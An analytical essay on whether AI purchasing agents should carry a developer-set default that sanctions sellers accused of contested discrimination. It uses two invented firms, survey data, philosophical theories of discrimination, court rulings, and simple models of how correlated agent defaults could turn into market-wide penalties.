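# One default moral rule for many AI purchasing agents: contested discrimination and market-wide sanctions

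## Purchasing agents, default rules and the argument in outline

A purchasing agent is an AI system that buys goods and services on a user's behalf. When someone types "order more printer paper" or "book a photographer for our wedding", the agent finds and compares sellers, picks one and pays. For anything the user leaves unspecified, it follows standing rules written in advance by its developer, meaning the company that trains the model or sets the agent's rules. Most of these rules concern routine matters such as price, delivery time and reviews.

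It is harder to decide what the agent should do when some people accuse a seller of discrimination, others defend the seller, and the user has said nothing about it. If the developer writes one rule for such cases, every copy of the agent follows it, and millions of people may end up spending their money according to one company's moral opinion. Without a rule, the agents buy from the seller as though nobody objected. The problem is most difficult when people agree on the facts and disagree only about whether the seller's conduct is wrong. False or doubtful accusations raise other problems, mostly about evidence.

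### From request to payment

*The Ultimate Guide to Agentic Commerce* (Aviso, 2025) divides an agent purchase into five stages. The user states a need, often with a budget. The agent then reasons about suppliers and their terms, pulls data from catalogues and marketplaces, pays, and tracks the delivery or arranges a return. In practice, the reasoning and data-gathering overlap.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studies how AI agents choose products in a mock online shop. The agent receives either a screenshot of the results page or a structured list of the same products, weighs price, ratings and reviews, and calls a function that puts one item in the cart. When the buyer had stated no requirements, the prompt told the agent to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". Real agents also need an instruction like this, and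 the buyer does not write it.

AI agents can now pay for purchases without a person at a checkout page. Stripe and OpenAI launched Instant Checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and Google and Shopify followed with the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Selling To AI*. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that Stripe's digital wallet, Link, generates a single-use virtual card when an agent buys. Users still have some control. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, as Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes, and many agents fill a basket and then ask for approval.

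A moral rule can enter this process at five points:

- Search. The agent words its query, or picks its directories, so that a firm never comes up.
- Filtering. The firm comes up and the agent drops it before comparing anything.
- Ranking. The firm stays in the comparison but carries a penalty, much as if it charged more.
- Refusal. The firm wins the comparison, or the user names it, and the agent declines to complete the purchase.
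- Warning. The agent reports the firm's conduct and leaves the decision to the user.

Users can see a refusal or a warning, and can argue with it or switch to another agent. They will usually not notice a rule applied during search, filtering or ranking, because the list the agent presents looks complete.

The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* distinguishes assistants that a shop owns, such as Amazon's Rufus, from assistants that compare merchants and may buy from any of them. A rule about which firms to avoid has the most scope in the second kind, because a shop's own assistant is unlikely to steer customers away from the shop. Some retailers block assistants that work across merchants. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reported that Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's agent.

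### How far agent buying has spread

At the end of 2026, many people use AI to shop, but few let it buy for them. State of AI distinguishes influence, where a model helped someone decide, from agentic checkout, where the agent completed the purchase. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports that in Salesforce's holiday survey, 31% of consumers had tried a personal agent and almost 20% had started their holiday shopping in an AI tool, but only 8% had let AI buy something for them. Visa found that 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to make payments, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

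Sales figures put completed purchases even lower. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that agents account for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, according to the same iProUP article. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) put agents' purchases over the busiest shopping week of the year at about $20 million. Those orders went through Link, as ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) explains, and Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments over the same days a year earlier. Link carries only part of the agent transactions that Stripe handles, so the true total is higher, but nothing suggests it is orders of magnitude higher. COINTURK reports that Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, saw agents place orders at 55% of the retailers it examined, but that agents made well under 1% of purchases.

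The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026, according to Digiday. Much larger published figures measure other things. eMarketer's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts "AI-driven commerce" at just under $50 billion, more than thirty times that forecast and roughly 3% of US e-commerce. Salesforce expected AI and agents to influence 21% of global online sales in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, but it sells shopping agents, and its estimate rests partly on market assumptions. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe's widely quoted 91% rise in AI traffic on Cyber Monday counts clicks on links from AI tools to US shops. Adobe's figure doesn't measure a share of sales.

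Purchasing by agents is growing fast from this tiny base. Daily spending through Stripe's wallet for agents rose almost eightyfold between early September and mid-November, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The same article reports that agents placed only about 500 of roughly 320 million Uber rides and orders in the last week of October. Merchants surveyed for PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* expect agents to complete 13% of digital sales within two years. This is a guess, since none of the merchants selling through their own site or app could consistently trace an AI visit to a sale. Bain's forecast of 15% to 25% of US online retail by 2030 includes every transaction that agents "initiate, influence or complete", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), so it is not a forecast of purchases agents make alone.

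A developer's rule can affect more purchases than the small share that AI agents complete. Most people who shop with AI use it to find products and then click "buy" themselves, an analyst told Marketplace. These shoppers choose from the list the assistant gave them. A rule that hides a firm during search or filtering therefore affects them too, although they can look elsewhere, whereas a rule that makes the agent refuse to complete a purchase does not.

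### Two firms and two defaults

A default is what the agent does when the user has given no instruction on the matter. A sanction is refusing, hiding or down-ranking a seller because of its conduct rather than its price or quality. By this definition a warning is not a sanction, though it may still reduce the seller's sales.

Two invented firms will serve as test cases. Firm A is a photographer that openly declines same-sex weddings. Firm B is a retailer that openly reserves a grant programme for Black founders. Each raises a contested discrimination question, meaning that informed people agree on what the firm does but disagree on whether it is wrongful discrimination.

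A moral default sanctions firms according to one answer to such a question. A price-and-quality default ignores the contested conduct and ranks sellers on price, quality and fit. The difference comes down to one term in a score:

score = value on price, quality and fit − m × d

Here d is 1 if the firm engages in the contested conduct and 0 if it does not, and m is the size of the penalty. If m is zero, the agent follows a price-and-quality default, and if m is very large, it effectively filters out firms that engage in the conduct. Allouah and colleagues fitted a similar model to agents' choices, with weights for price, ratings, reviews and position on the page, but they did not study sellers' conduct. The penalty term is added here for illustration.

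Suppose a man and a woman ask their agent to book a photographer for 12 June for no more than $2,500, and give no other instructions. Three photographers with equal ratings are free that day. Firm A charges $2,000, and the other two charge $2,200 and $2,400.

Under a price-and-quality default, the agent books Firm A. Under a moral default that counts Firm A's policy as wrongful, the outcome depends on where in the process the agent applies the rule. If a filter removes Firm A, the couple pay $200 more and may never learn that the cheaper photographer existed. If the agent applies a ranking penalty worth $150, Firm A still ranks first, but a penalty worth $300 moves the booking to the next photographer. If the rule requires the agent to refuse, it tells the couple that Firm A offers the best price but that it will not make the booking.

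If two women send the same request, the price-and-quality default also passes over Firm A, but for lack of fit. Firm A would not photograph their wedding, so an agent that booked it would have failed at its task. This is not a sanction, even though Firm A loses the job either way. Whether passing over a seller is a sanction depends on the reason for it, and a sanction and a choice based on fit can look the same from outside.

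A purchasing agent would never rule out Firm B on grounds of fit. The firm's grant programme concerns founders who apply for money. A customer who wants a desk lamp gets the same lamp at the same price whatever the grant rules are, so only a moral default would lead the agent to order from another firm.

Some people condemn only Firm A, some only Firm B, some both and some neither, depending on their view of what makes discrimination wrong. A developer that wants its agents to act on a moral verdict must pick one of these four positions. If it concludes that neither firm does wrong, its agents will make the same purchases as they would under a price-and-quality default, so nobody can tell from the purchases alone whether the developer found both firms blameless or declined to judge them.

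### The argument

Parts of the case against a moral default are familiar from debates about boycotts, defaults and market power, but no published work appears to set out the full argument. What follows is a reconstruction.

1. Informed people agree on what the firm does and disagree on whether it is wrongful discrimination.
2. Most users never instruct their agent on the question, so the developer's default governs their purchases.
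3. Agents that share the default treat the same firm in the same way.
4. Added together, the sales the firm loses are large.
5. The users whose money the agents withhold did not choose to withhold it.
6. Therefore the developer's answer to a contested moral question acts as a penalty on the firm across the whole market.

The first premise holds for Firms A and B by stipulation. For real firms, someone has to decide which disagreements count as informed, and others can dispute that decision.

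The second premise concerns the opt-out rate, the share of users who change a default. The third concerns correlation, which is how far agents' decisions about the same firm move together, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones. If a developer has written a fixed list of firms to avoid, correlation among its agents is close to 1 almost by definition. It may be lower if the rule is a vague instruction that the model applies afresh each time. It may also be lower across the market if developers adopt different rules, and Allouah and colleagues found that different companies' models favour different products from the same selection.

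The fourth premise looks weak on the figures for late 2026. If agents handle 0.2% of online spending and all of them refused to buy from a typical firm, it would lose about 0.2% of its online sales. The premise therefore depends either on future growth in agents' share of spending or on the wider group of shoppers who let an assistant draw up the list and then buy for themselves.

Much of the philosophical disagreement concerns the fifth premise. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) counts "personal and ethical authorship" among the things shopping gives people, and mentions buyers who seek out fair-trade coffee or cruelty-free cosmetics. A couple whose agent skips Firm A without telling them exercise no such authorship. But they did pick the agent and may have been able to change the setting, so a defender of moral defaults can reply that leaving an easily changed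 setting alone is a choice, though a limited one.

The conclusion only describes an effect, so someone who is sure that Firm A does wrong can accept all six steps and welcome the penalty. The argument needs a further premise to show that developers should not set moral defaults. That premise could be, for instance, that no single company should hold this much power over a question on which informed people disagree, or that a firm can fairly complain if it meets the same refusal everywhere.

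The opposing worry is that having no moral default also harms people. Agents that ignore Firm A's policy will send it money from people who would have objected if asked, and the couples it turns away are harmed as a result. A default that considers only price and quality also shapes the market, because when millions of agents ignore how a firm treats people, the firm loses a commercial reason to treat them better.

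## When people agree on the facts but not on whether it is wrongful discrimination

Disputes about real sellers are more complicated than the hypothetical cases of Firms A and B, because people often disagree about several things at once, and some of those disagreements are not moral.

### Four kinds of dispute

Take a photographer who has turned down a same-sex couple. People can disagree about:

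- What happened. The couple say he refused when he learned that they were both women. He says he was already booked that day. His calendar and emails could settle it.
- What the law allows. He admits the refusal. His lawyer argues that the Constitution protects it, and the state's lawyer argues that a statute forbids it. A court can settle this, at least for its own territory.
- Whether the conduct is wrong. Two neighbours accept the facts and the court's ruling. One thinks he treated the couple as lesser people. The other thinks he only declined to celebrate something he doesn't believe in.
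- Whether the wrong deserves a buyer's penalty. Two customers both think he behaved badly. One hires somebody else. The other hires him anyway, because she thinks customers should judge photographers by their photographs.

A developer setting a moral default has to decide both whether the conduct is wrong and whether buyers should penalise it. The developer could conclude that Firm A's conduct is wrong and still set the penalty to zero.

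Penalties can also be discriminatory, because customers can discriminate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of a customer who won't buy from a shopkeeper of a certain religion. A photographer who refuses same-sex weddings because of his faith may complain that a boycott discriminates against him in the same way. The boycotters can answer that they would also avoid a secular photographer with the same policy. He can defend his refusals in much the same way, by saying that he would turn down a same-sex wedding even if a straight parent made the booking. Both replies depend on separating what someone does from who they are, and people disagree about when that separation is honest.

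### What makes discrimination wrong

Philosophers often start from a neutral definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, to discriminate against someone is to disadvantage them because of a trait they have. Firm B discriminates under this definition, since it excludes founders because of their race. Firm A does too, unless one accepts that it objects only to a kind of ceremony. Some philosophers narrow the definition to traits that mark out disadvantaged groups, so in their view Firm B doesn't discriminate against white founders.

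In ordinary speech, "discrimination" suggests wrongdoing. An agent that warns its user "this seller discriminates" therefore implies that the seller has acted wrongly, even if the statement is true under the neutral definition.

Four accounts of what makes discrimination wrong have shaped the recent debate.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An act demeans someone if it expresses that they are of lesser worth and the person acting has power over them. History and convention determine what the act expresses, so neither good intentions nor a lack of bad effects can excuse it. A critic of Firm A will point to the long history of treating gay couples as unfit for marriage. A defender can accept Hellman's account and reply that the refusal expresses a view of marriage, not of anyone's worth, or that one photographer among several has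 little power over a couple. Firm B is easier to defend on this account because white founders have no comparable history of exclusion from business finance for being white, so leaving them out does not send the same message. Asian, Hispanic and Native American founders can point to such a history, but it is still hard to read a grant for Black founders as saying that these other groups are inferior.

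Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong when it reflects an attitude of disrespect for the people who lose out. To respect people as equals, a decision-maker must give their interests the same weight as anyone else's and must not favour others without justification. Firm A's policy could meet or fail this standard. If the photographer takes the couple's disappointment seriously and turns down every ceremony that conflicts with his beliefs, including the remarriage of a divorced friend, he can fairly claim to have respected them. If he makes an exception for the friend but not for the two women, he has probably discounted their interests. The published policy could be identical in both cases, so a purchasing agent cannot tell from reading it which case applies.

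On Eidelson's account, the question about Firm B becomes whether its partiality is justified. Supporters of such schemes cite the shortage of Black-owned businesses. The Heritage Foundation's *Appeals Court Delivers Stinging Blow Against Racist Discrimination* opposes a similar grant, arguing that nothing can justify racial discrimination, whoever benefits.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and he gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. Two women who can't hire Firm A pay $200 more for the next photographer and suffer the insult of being turned away. Firm A also adds a little to the disadvantages that gay people face as a group. These contributions add up when refusals are common, but critics object that a single firm's share may be too small to make its conduct wrong. Firm B directs money towards a worse-off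 group, and Lippert-Rasmussen's account seems to imply that nobody can wrongfully discriminate against a better-off group, which a poor white founder might dispute.

Another version of the harm account can lead to the opposite conclusion about Firm B. The philosopher Richard Arneson has suggested that discrimination may be wrong because it breaks a social rule that reduces harm overall, even when a particular breach harms nobody. Someone who thinks a flat ban on choosing by race works better than case-by-case judgement can therefore condemn Firm B without showing that it seriously hurt anyone.

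Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination fails to treat people as equals. *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (Hellman, 2020) summarises three ways her theory says this can happen: discrimination may subordinate people unfairly, infringe a freedom they are entitled to, or deny them access to basic goods. The freedom is "deliberative freedom", the ability to make decisions about one's life without constantly having to count a trait such as one's sexuality as a drawback.

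This account makes the strongest case against Firm A. A couple who must ask every florist, caterer and photographer whether they serve people like them have lost some deliberative freedom, even if they end up with a good wedding. But Moreau limits the right where it would unduly set back other people's interests, and the photographer's defenders will say his conscience is one of those interests. Firm B's grant is probably not wrongful on Moreau's account. It does not lower white founders' standing in society, it counts their race against them in one application rather than throughout their lives, and nobody needs it to take part in society as an equal.

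So a developer can't settle whether a firm's conduct is wrongful discrimination by choosing a theory. The accounts lead to different verdicts on Firm B mainly because they differ on whether it matters that the excluded group is better off. People who share an account can still reach opposite verdicts on Firm A, because they disagree about what the refusal expresses, how the photographer reasons or how much his conscience should count.

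### What surveys show

PRRI, a US research institute that polls on religion and public life, has asked about cases like Firm A for years. PRRI (2026) surveyed 22,111 people online between 28 February and 8 December 2025. Of these, 72% favoured laws protecting gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination in jobs, housing and "public accommodations" (businesses open to the public), and 25% opposed such laws.

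Opinion divides more evenly when the question describes a refusal. PRRI also asks whether people favour or oppose allowing a small business owner to refuse products or services to gay or lesbian people if serving them would violate the owner's religious beliefs (wording from a round of 40,509 interviews, quoted in Faithwire, 2017). In PRRI's 2024 survey of more than 22,000 adults, 58% opposed allowing such refusals (Religion News Service), while 75% favoured the anti-discrimination laws (PRRI, *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States*, 2025).

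Shops are public accommodations, so the two questions overlap. If the same people answered both, at least 17% of them favoured the laws but did not oppose religious refusals. These people may want a general law with an exemption for religious owners, which is a coherent position, or they may react differently when a question mentions a small business and its owner's faith. Either way, a developer who wanted to show broad public support for sanctioning Firm A would cite the first question, and Firm A would cite the second.

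Other results vary with the wording as well:

- The group. In April 2019 PRRI asked whether a small business owner should be allowed to refuse to serve each of six groups on religious grounds. In PRRI's *Increasing Support for Religiously Based Service Refusals* (2019), between 15% and 30% said yes, depending on which group the question named. For atheists the figure was 24%, up from 15% in 2014.
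- The principle or the rule. In PRRI's *New Survey Finds Strong Majorities of Americans* (2026), 71% agreed that transgender people deserve the same rights as other Americans, but only 40% opposed bills requiring them to use the bathroom of their sex assigned at birth.
- The survey around the question. National Catholic Reporter gives 57% as the share who opposed religious refusals in PRRI's data for 2018. Christianity Today (2018) reports 49% from another PRRI survey in the same year, which also asked about wedding vendors. Thinking about weddings may have shifted some answers, and sampling may explain part of the gap.

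Opinion also differs widely between groups within the country. In PRRI's 2022 data, 86% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans opposed letting small businesses refuse gay or lesbian customers, according to Christian Today's *LGBTQ Americans tend to be younger and have no religion*. In 2024, most Catholics, Jews, Muslims and Black Protestants opposed such refusals, while most white evangelical Protestants, Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses supported them. In the 2018 survey that Christianity Today covered, 63% of Black Americans and 44% of white Americans were opposed.

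All the questions about refusals concern what the law should allow, not whether the owner does wrong, and people can think that a refusal is wrong but should be legal. Reporters tend to merge the two. For example, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried a report that most Americans think it's "wrong" for businesses to refuse LGBTQ customers on religious grounds, although PRRI had asked whether it should be allowed. To decide on a moral default, a developer would need a poll with separate questions on whether a refusal is wrong, whether it should be legal, and whether customers should take their business elsewhere.

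### What the courts have settled

Courts have ruled on real cases similar to those of both firms. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), web designer Lorie Smith wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings, and feared that Colorado would punish her under its anti-discrimination law. She and the state had agreed in writing on many of the facts, including that she would gladly work with gay clients on other projects, that she would refuse content contradicting her religious beliefs whoever ordered it, and that each wedding site would be a customised, expressive work.

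The Court held, by six votes to three, that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars Colorado from forcing her to create expressive designs with messages she disagrees with. Justice Sotomayor's dissent argued that the law regulates conduct rather than speech and that the Constitution gives no right to refuse service to a disfavoured group. The case shows that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about how to describe them. The majority saw a designer turning down a message, while the dissent saw a business turning away customers.

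The ruling does not settle whether Firm A may refuse. The majority set aside the dissent's hypothetical cases about photographers and admitted that deciding which services count as expressive can "raise difficult questions". The Congressional Research Service's *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) adds that the Court did not say what level of scrutiny it had applied, and that lower courts will have to decide whether a state could still force a business to serve an interracial wedding. In some parts of the US, Firm A may not need a constitutional defence, because only about half of the states expressly prohibit businesses from discriminating by sexual orientation.

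The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Lee v Ashers Baking Co.* (2018), when it ruled for a bakery in Northern Ireland that had declined to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. In a sentence that the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted, the judges wrote that the less favourable treatment "was afforded to the message not to the man". That reasoning fits a slogan well, but it doesn't settle whether photographing a wedding conveys a message, so a British version of Firm A could not safely rely on it.

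The closest case to Firm B is the Eleventh Circuit's *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund Management, LLC* (2024). Fearless Fund, an Atlanta venture capital firm, ran a contest that offered $20,000 grants to businesses at least 51% owned by Black women. The Alliance, a group that campaigns against racial preferences, sued on behalf of business owners who were not Black women. Its claim relied on section 1981, a federal statute that prohibits racial discrimination in making contracts.

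The appeals court decided that the Alliance could sue, that the contest was "substantially likely" to violate section 1981, and that the First Amendment was unlikely to protect the contest. The court ordered a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. One of the three judges dissented on whether the Alliance's members had suffered a real injury. According to Courthouse News, she compared the suit to a footballer "flopping" to win a penalty.

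The two sides settled in September 2024, before a final judgment, and Fearless Fund closed the contest for good. The fund's lawyer called the settlement a "positive outcome" (Michigan Public, 2024). The Alliance said it had encouraged the fund to admit Hispanic, Asian, Native American and white women, but that the fund had chosen to end the contest instead. According to JD Supra, the appeals court's opinion binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2024) describes race-based grants as still in a "legal gray zone".

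The Fearless Fund ruling depended heavily on whether the contest was a contract. The contest's original rules told entrants that they were entering a contract, and winners gave the fund the right to use their names, images and ideas in return for the money. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that charitable grants may count as contracts depending on their requirements. Firm B might therefore comply with section 1981 if it gave its money away and asked for nothing in return, but few people would change their moral view of the programme as a result.

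Free-speech rulings leave the moral question open for a different reason. The majority in 303 Creative stressed that the First Amendment protects speech that others find "misguided, or even hurtful". Someone can agree that Lorie Smith had a right to refuse and still think she was wrong to do so. Most of these disputes are about lawful conduct that many people condemn, and a developer that relied on the law alone would have no way to judge it.

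### A test for "contested"

A developer needs some way to tell contested questions from settled ones, especially if it plans to sanction only conduct that nearly everyone condemns. The following test is a proposal, not an established standard. A question about a firm's conduct is contested in a given country if:

1. both sides accept the same basic account of what the firm does;
2. each answer has the support of at least a fifth of adults under every fair wording, or of most of the people whom the firm turns away; and
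3. each answer follows from a serious account of what makes discrimination wrong, without false beliefs about the people concerned.

The threshold of a fifth is a judgement call. A much lower one would be risky, because changes in wording can move results by 15 points or more. The clause about people turned away protects groups too small to reach the threshold on their own.

Firm A's conduct counts as contested. Even on the broad question about anti-discrimination laws, which is the least favourable to Firm A, opposition was 21% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Those figures are close to the threshold, and the question was about law, so a poll asking directly whether the conduct is wrong could change the result. Firm B meets the first and third conditions, but the evidence on the second is weaker. A lawsuit and a campaign show that organised groups disagree about race-restricted grants, but not how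 many people do.

#### A view held by 3% of people

Suppose 3% of adults think it wrong for a shop to give discounts to pensioners, because the discount excludes the young. Unless most young customers share this view, it fails the second condition, and a developer could treat the question as settled. The 3% could still be right. Small minorities have been right about moral questions before, and any threshold will sometimes exclude a minority that is right.

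The result changes if the 3% are the people the shop turns away. If a shop refuses to serve members of a small religion, and nearly all of them think this is wrong while everyone else is indifferent, the question is contested. Giving the members' opinion extra weight is itself a moral choice, and a developer that uses the test should say so.

#### A question split by country

Imagine that 95% of people in one country condemn a practice and 95% in another accept it. Under the test, the question is settled in both countries, with opposite answers. A developer could give its agents a different default in each country, but it is unclear which should apply when a user in the first buys from a seller in the second, because the user's money and the seller's livelihood are both at stake. It seems safest to treat the question as contested whenever the buyer's and seller's countries disagree. This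 would make many international purchases contested, and some developers will dislike having agents that condemn a firm in one country and recommend it in another.

#### A past consensus that people now reject

Racial segregation in shops was once legal and widely accepted in parts of the United States. A test based only on majority opinion would have wrongly settled the question in favour of segregation. The clause about people turned away prevents this, since most Black customers rejected segregation. The question would then have counted as contested, but a developer following the test might still have declined to penalise segregated shops. Any rule that treats disagreement as a reason for restraint carries that risk.

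Today the test rules out segregation, but less easily than one might expect. In PRRI's 2019 survey, at least 15% of Americans would have let small businesses refuse service on religious grounds to any of the six groups in the question, including African Americans. That is only slightly below a fifth. The third condition rules out segregation more clearly, because a shop that turns Black people away demeans them, discounts their interests and adds to their subordination, and it has no plausible defence under any of the four accounts.

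A photographer who serves Black customers but declines interracial weddings is a harder case. He can use all of Firm A's defences, including the claim that he objects to a ceremony and not to anyone's worth. If those defences satisfy the third condition for Firm A, they seem to satisfy it for him too. The test can then distinguish the two photographers only by how many people, and how many of the couples turned away, take each side. Critics of Firm A will say this is a weakness of the test, since a prejudice isn't more respectable because more people share it. A defender of Firm A has to explain what else distinguishes the two refusals, perhaps by arguing that the sex of the partners bears on what a marriage is and their race doesn't, but that is the claim the two sides dispute.

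#### Disagreement and truth

One objection to this approach is that disagreement doesn't show there is no right answer. People disagreed about segregation, and those who defended it were wrong. If Firm A's or Firm B's conduct is wrong, it stays wrong however many people approve.

The objection is correct, but it is compatible with the test. Calling a question contested describes what people believe and their reasons, and leaves open who is right. Disagreement can still matter to a developer in two ways.

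If many people know the same facts as a developer, reason carefully and reach the opposite conclusion about whether something is wrongful discrimination, the developer has some reason to wonder whether it has made a mistake. How strong that reason is depends on how they reached their view. A million people who repeat one preacher or columnist add little to what that person thought. This leaves open whether many independent judgements would add more. A developer that has examined the other side's arguments and found a clear error in them may reasonably stay confident.

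The other concerns authority. Being right about Firm A doesn't by itself entitle the developer to act on that verdict with other people's money. A financial adviser may be right that a client should give more to charity, but she has no right to donate the client's money without asking. So someone can be certain that Firm A does wrong and still oppose a moral default. They can also support one if they think the harm to couples outweighs the lack of permission. Many people would similarly want an agent to refuse to buy from a shop with a "whites only" sign, even if its user had never mentioned discrimination.

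## How one default rule becomes a market-wide sanction

When one couple's agent passes over Firm A, the photographer loses one wedding. To illustrate what he loses across the market, we can count how many of 100 of his bookings the same rule can affect. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose couples make 40 of the 100 bookings through purchasing agents. Agents from the developer with the moral default make half of those, or 20. Nine in ten of that developer's users leave the default alone, which brings the number down to 18. If the rule sends all 18 to other photographers, Firm A loses 18% of its sales. In general:

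lost share of sales = a × c × k × r

- a is the share of the firm's sales made through agents (0.4 in the example).
- c is the developer's share of those agent sales (0.5).
- k is the share of the developer's users who keep the default (0.9).
- r is the share of the remaining purchases that the rule diverts to other sellers (1).

The formula is simple arithmetic and does not come from a published source. It assumes that users who keep the default would have bought from the firm as often as users who change it.

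Both a and c are hard to estimate. If a rule hides Firm A from an assistant's search results, then a should also include sales to people who buy for themselves from those results. In *Algorithmic Consumers*, an early legal study of software that shops for people, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) point out that users have less reason to check such searches as they become more reliable. The value of c depends on who sets the rule, because many shopping apps run on a model that another company trained. Anthropic, for example, lets businesses that build on its Claude models change many of the defaults. If an app switches the moral default off, its sales no longer count towards c.

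### Refusing, hiding and down-ranking

The value of r depends on the kind of sanction. A hidden filter diverts nearly every purchase for which another seller will do, because users don't know about the filter. An open refusal diverts fewer, because some couples will book the photographer themselves. If half the couples do, r is 0.5 and the loss falls from 18% to 9%.

Down-ranking a firm diverts only the purchases it would have won narrowly. Suppose Firm A would have won ten bookings, beating the next photographer by $50, $100, $100, $150, $200, $250, $300, $400, $600 and $900. A penalty worth $175 diverts the four closest bookings, so r is 0.4 and the firm loses 7.2% of its sales. A penalty worth $350 diverts seven, for a loss of 12.6%. Firm A can win some of these bookings back by cutting its price, which would not help against a filter, so a ranking penalty works much like a fee on each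 sale.

The same penalty would hurt Firm B much more. Other shops stock the same desk lamp at almost the same price, and Firm B may beat them by only 20 cents. A one-dollar penalty would then divert nearly all its agent sales. Where most competing offers are this close, a small penalty that a developer may think of as a tie-breaker has almost the same effect as a ban.

Such exclusion can also be hard to detect. Gal and Elkin-Koren note that an algorithm can covertly exclude an efficient supplier by using criteria that give its offers little weight. Their example is a rule against certain package sizes, which shuts out a supplier that sells only in those sizes even if the buyer doesn't care about package size.

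### Who accounts for the 18%

The total does not show how many of the users behind it agree with the sanction. Suppose that 30% of the developer's users think Firm A's policy is wrongful discrimination, that a fifth of these would have set the sanction themselves, and that everyone who changes the default rejects the view behind it. The developer's agents handle 20% of Firm A's sales, and the loss divides as follows:

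| Users | Share of the developer's users | Firm A's lost sales, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Share the view and would have set the sanction | 6% | 1.2 |
| Share the view but would not have acted | 24% | 4.8 |
| Do not share the view and keep the default | 60% | 12 |
| Do not share the view and change the default | 10% | 0 |

Defenders of the moral default will point to the users who make up the 4.8 points. These users condemn the policy, but they never looked for the setting, didn't know which photographers had such a policy, or saw that one lost booking would change nothing. The default lets them act together without effort. But some of them may object to penalising sellers for their conduct at all, so the default can add at most 4.8 points with its users' approval.

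Critics will point to the 12 points, because two thirds of the loss comes from users who don't think Firm A does anything wrong. That share alone is ten times what users would have withheld if they had decided for themselves.

A price-and-quality default also goes against some users' views, since it sends Firm A the 4.8 points from people who condemn its policy. On these figures, the moral default overrides 60% of users and the price-and-quality default overrides 24%. If the opt-out rate stays at 10% and a fifth of those who condemn the policy would still act alone, the two defaults override equal numbers when half of all users condemn it, and the moral default overrides fewer when more than half do. This count treats both mistakes as equally bad, which neither side has to accept.

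### From lost sales to lost profit

Whether a firm survives an 18% loss depends on its costs. The contribution margin is the share of each sale left after the costs that sale adds, such as an assistant's pay for the day and the printed album. Suppose Firm A photographs 50 weddings a year at $2,000 each and has a contribution margin of 40%. Its sales of $100,000 leave $40,000 after those costs. Rent, insurance and the photographer's own salary come to $35,000 however many couples book, so the profit is $5,000, or 5% of sales.

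Each 1% of sales lost reduces contribution by $400. The firm therefore breaks even after losing 12.5% (the profit margin divided by the contribution margin) of its sales.

| Who withholds their bookings | Sales lost | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $5,000 |
| Users who would have acted anyway | 1.2% | $4,520 |
| All the developer's users who share the view | 6% | $2,600 |
| (Break-even point) | 12.5% | $0 |
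| All who keep the default | 18% | −$2,200 |
| The same, if every developer adopts the rule | 36% | −$9,400 |

The users who would have acted on their own would have little effect on Firm A. Even if everyone who shares the view withheld their bookings, Firm A would stay in business with about half its profit. It makes a loss only when the default adds users who don't share the view. If every developer adopts the same rule, c rises from 0.5 to 1 and the loss doubles to 36%.

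A firm with the same contribution margin but a profit of 20% could lose half its sales and still break even. Given time, a firm can also move to a cheaper studio or raise its prices. The firms most at risk are those with thin profits and costs they can't quickly cut.

### One decision or a million

The calculation so far assumes that the developer adopts the rule. Before the developer decides, nobody knows which rule its agents will follow, and a firm may face a much bigger gamble when one company decides for everyone.

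Suppose each of a million agents has a 30% chance of sanctioning Firm A. If a million users decide separately, very close to 300,000 agents will sanction it. If one developer decides for them all, there is a 30% chance that every agent sanctions Firm A and a 70% chance that none does. The average is the same. (In the earlier example a default also raised the average, because few users would have acted alone. Holding the average fixed shows what correlation does by itself.)

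The spread around that average depends on the correlation between the agents' decisions, written ρ. Let p be the chance that any one agent sanctions the firm, and N the number of agents. One agent's yes-or-no decision has a variance of p(1−p), and any two decisions have a covariance of ρp(1−p). To get the variance of the share of agents that sanction the firm, add up the N variances and the N(N−1) covariances, then divide by N²:

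variance = p(1−p)[1/N + (1−1/N)ρ]

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for teams of AI agents that vote on an answer. The algebra is the same for agents that decide whether to buy. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance. For p = 0.3 and a million agents:

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the sanctioning share | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
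|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 percentage points | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 14.5 percentage points | 10 |
| 1 | 46 percentage points | 1 |

Even slight correlation between agents' decisions removes most of the protection that large numbers give. At ρ = 0.1, a million agents are only as predictable as ten people deciding independently. Adding more agents barely helps because, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) notes, the equivalent number of independent decision-makers can never exceed 1/ρ.

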